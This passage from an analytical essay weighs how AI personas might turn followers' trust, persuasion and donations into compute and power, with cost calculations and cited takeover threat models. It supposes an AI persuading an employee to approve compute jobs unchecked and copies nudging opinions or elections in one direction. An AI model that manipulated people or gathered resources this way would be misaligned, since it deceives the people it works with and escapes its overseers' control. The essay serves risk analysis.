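The newsletter persona's steadier income of $10,000 a month, from 200,000 followers, would keep three or four H100s running all the time. That is 46 seconds of one chip per follower per month. Truth Terminal's model has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and just fit on two 80-gigabyte H100s. The newsletter could therefore pay to keep its persona running on a model of that size, with one or two chips to spare.

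An AI agent's income from its followers could not pay for a leading AI company's research. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2,860 a month each would cost $286 million a month. At five cents a month per follower, the agent would need 5.7 billion followers to cover that, or more than two-thirds of the world's population.

Asking people individually might bring in more. In another part of Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, an AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised nearly three times as much per person as the canvassers, a difference of 10.8 pence, which implies that it raised about 16 pence per person. At that rate, 20 conversations would pay for an hour of an H100.

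If each of the newsletter's 200,000 followers gave 16 pence once, that would raise £32,000, about as much as the newsletter makes in four months. A persona that asked for its own running costs might get less, because participants in the experiment were giving away a bonus they had just received, to a charity they probably knew. On the other hand, participants could give no more than £1, while the canvassing team had raised an average of £36.50 per donor in their real work for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

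### Do small gains in many copies add up?

Suppose a model has a slight tendency to win people's trust or change their opinions, too weak to notice in any one conversation. Over a million conversations, the total effect depends on whether the individual effects push in the same direction.

Suppose a million conversations each move someone's opinion by 0.01 points. If all the shifts are in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 points. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10 points. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they may well tend to push the same way, but operators' instructions and users' own opinions can make the direction vary between conversations.

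Copies of an AI that all push in the same direction can affect an election without ever communicating, because the votes are added together. Carlsmith similarly warns that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. But the gains must also be held in one place for anyone to use them.

If one follower in a hundred still pays $5 a month, a thousand personas with 200 followers each earn the same $10,000 in total as one persona with 200,000. But if each persona belongs to a different operator, each operator gets only $10 a month, enough to rent an H100 for two and a half hours.

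A shared name helps to combine such gains. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a forum discussion, suggests that an AI could become a rallying point for people who are unhappy with how things are but wouldn't otherwise organise. Each person would only have to expect the others to rally around it too, so the AI wouldn't have to be a mastermind. But they would all need to know its name, and a thousand assistants with different names could each be popular without any of them being known to everyone.

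Copies of the same AI may work against each other. One copy of ChatGPT may help a landlord write a demand for rent while another helps the tenant refuse it. Both users may come to trust ChatGPT more, but neither copy can use that trust to get anything for itself. OpenAI can, because it owns the name, collects the subscriptions and can change how all the copies behave. The developer is therefore much better placed than the AI to combine many small gains in trust.

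Adding more copies of an agent may also bring diminishing returns. Sharp and colleagues report that when agents are very alike, their outputs overlap and the benefit of running more of them can shrink sharply. This evidence is about solving tasks, but an audience's attention is also limited, and ten near-identical posts are unlikely to attract ten times the interest of one. Reid and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a population of agents could acquire abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. To gain social capital this way, the agents would probably need to coordinate, for example by recommending one another.

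When copies of an AI agent share a name, a scandal caused by one copy damages the reputation of all of them. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a one-in-10,000 chance per month of causing a scandal that ruins the name they use. If each copy has its own name, the group loses an average of 0.01% of its reputation per month. If they all use one name, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10% per month, and about 70% over a year.

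This exaggerates the danger for large brands, which often survive scandals, and the operator can correct a fault in all the copies once someone notices it. But a thousand copies under one name can build a reputation much faster than one copy can, and any of them can damage it. Money is safer in this respect, since a dollar in one copy's wallet buys just as much after another copy causes a scandal, unless someone freezes the wallet.

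### Is trust the cheapest route or the weakest?

An AI that people trust can ask for resources, while one that steals money or hacks into a data centre has to defeat people who are trying to stop it. Truth Terminal got its first bitcoin by asking, and the AI Village got its volunteers the same way. Carlsmith notes that even an AI with unintended aims could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Security teams are unlikely to treat sales to satisfied customers as evidence of an attack.

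But people can withdraw support they give willingly. Followers can leave, customers can cancel, and a company can retire a model despite protests from its admirers. An AI that relies entirely on trust has to keep earning it, while one that owns a thousand chips can use them for unpopular purposes as long as someone supplies the electricity.

Both descriptions are accurate, but withdrawing trust mostly protects what people have not yet handed over. A disappointed donor usually can't get last year's gift back, and a voter can't undo the last election. Social capital is therefore most dangerous as a first step, when an AI or its operator exchanges it for something that doesn't depend on trust. Judging by the newsletter calculation, this is a slow way to acquire large amounts of compute from ordinary followers.

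Winning the trust of a few well-placed people could be much faster. Suppose one employee can approve jobs on 1,000 H100s. Renting those chips for a month would cost $2.9 million, as much as the newsletter would earn from 57 million followers. An AI that persuaded this employee to approve its requests without checking them would not need an audience. The company could revoke the approval, but only after somebody noticed what the AI was doing with the chips.

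People also need a realistic way to stop using an AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture and social life runs through AI, those who refuse to use it will miss out on more. Users might then keep relying on an AI they no longer trust.

AI systems will need human cooperation as long as they can't maintain their own power plants and chip factories. Clark reports two forecasts of when they could. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks it could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.
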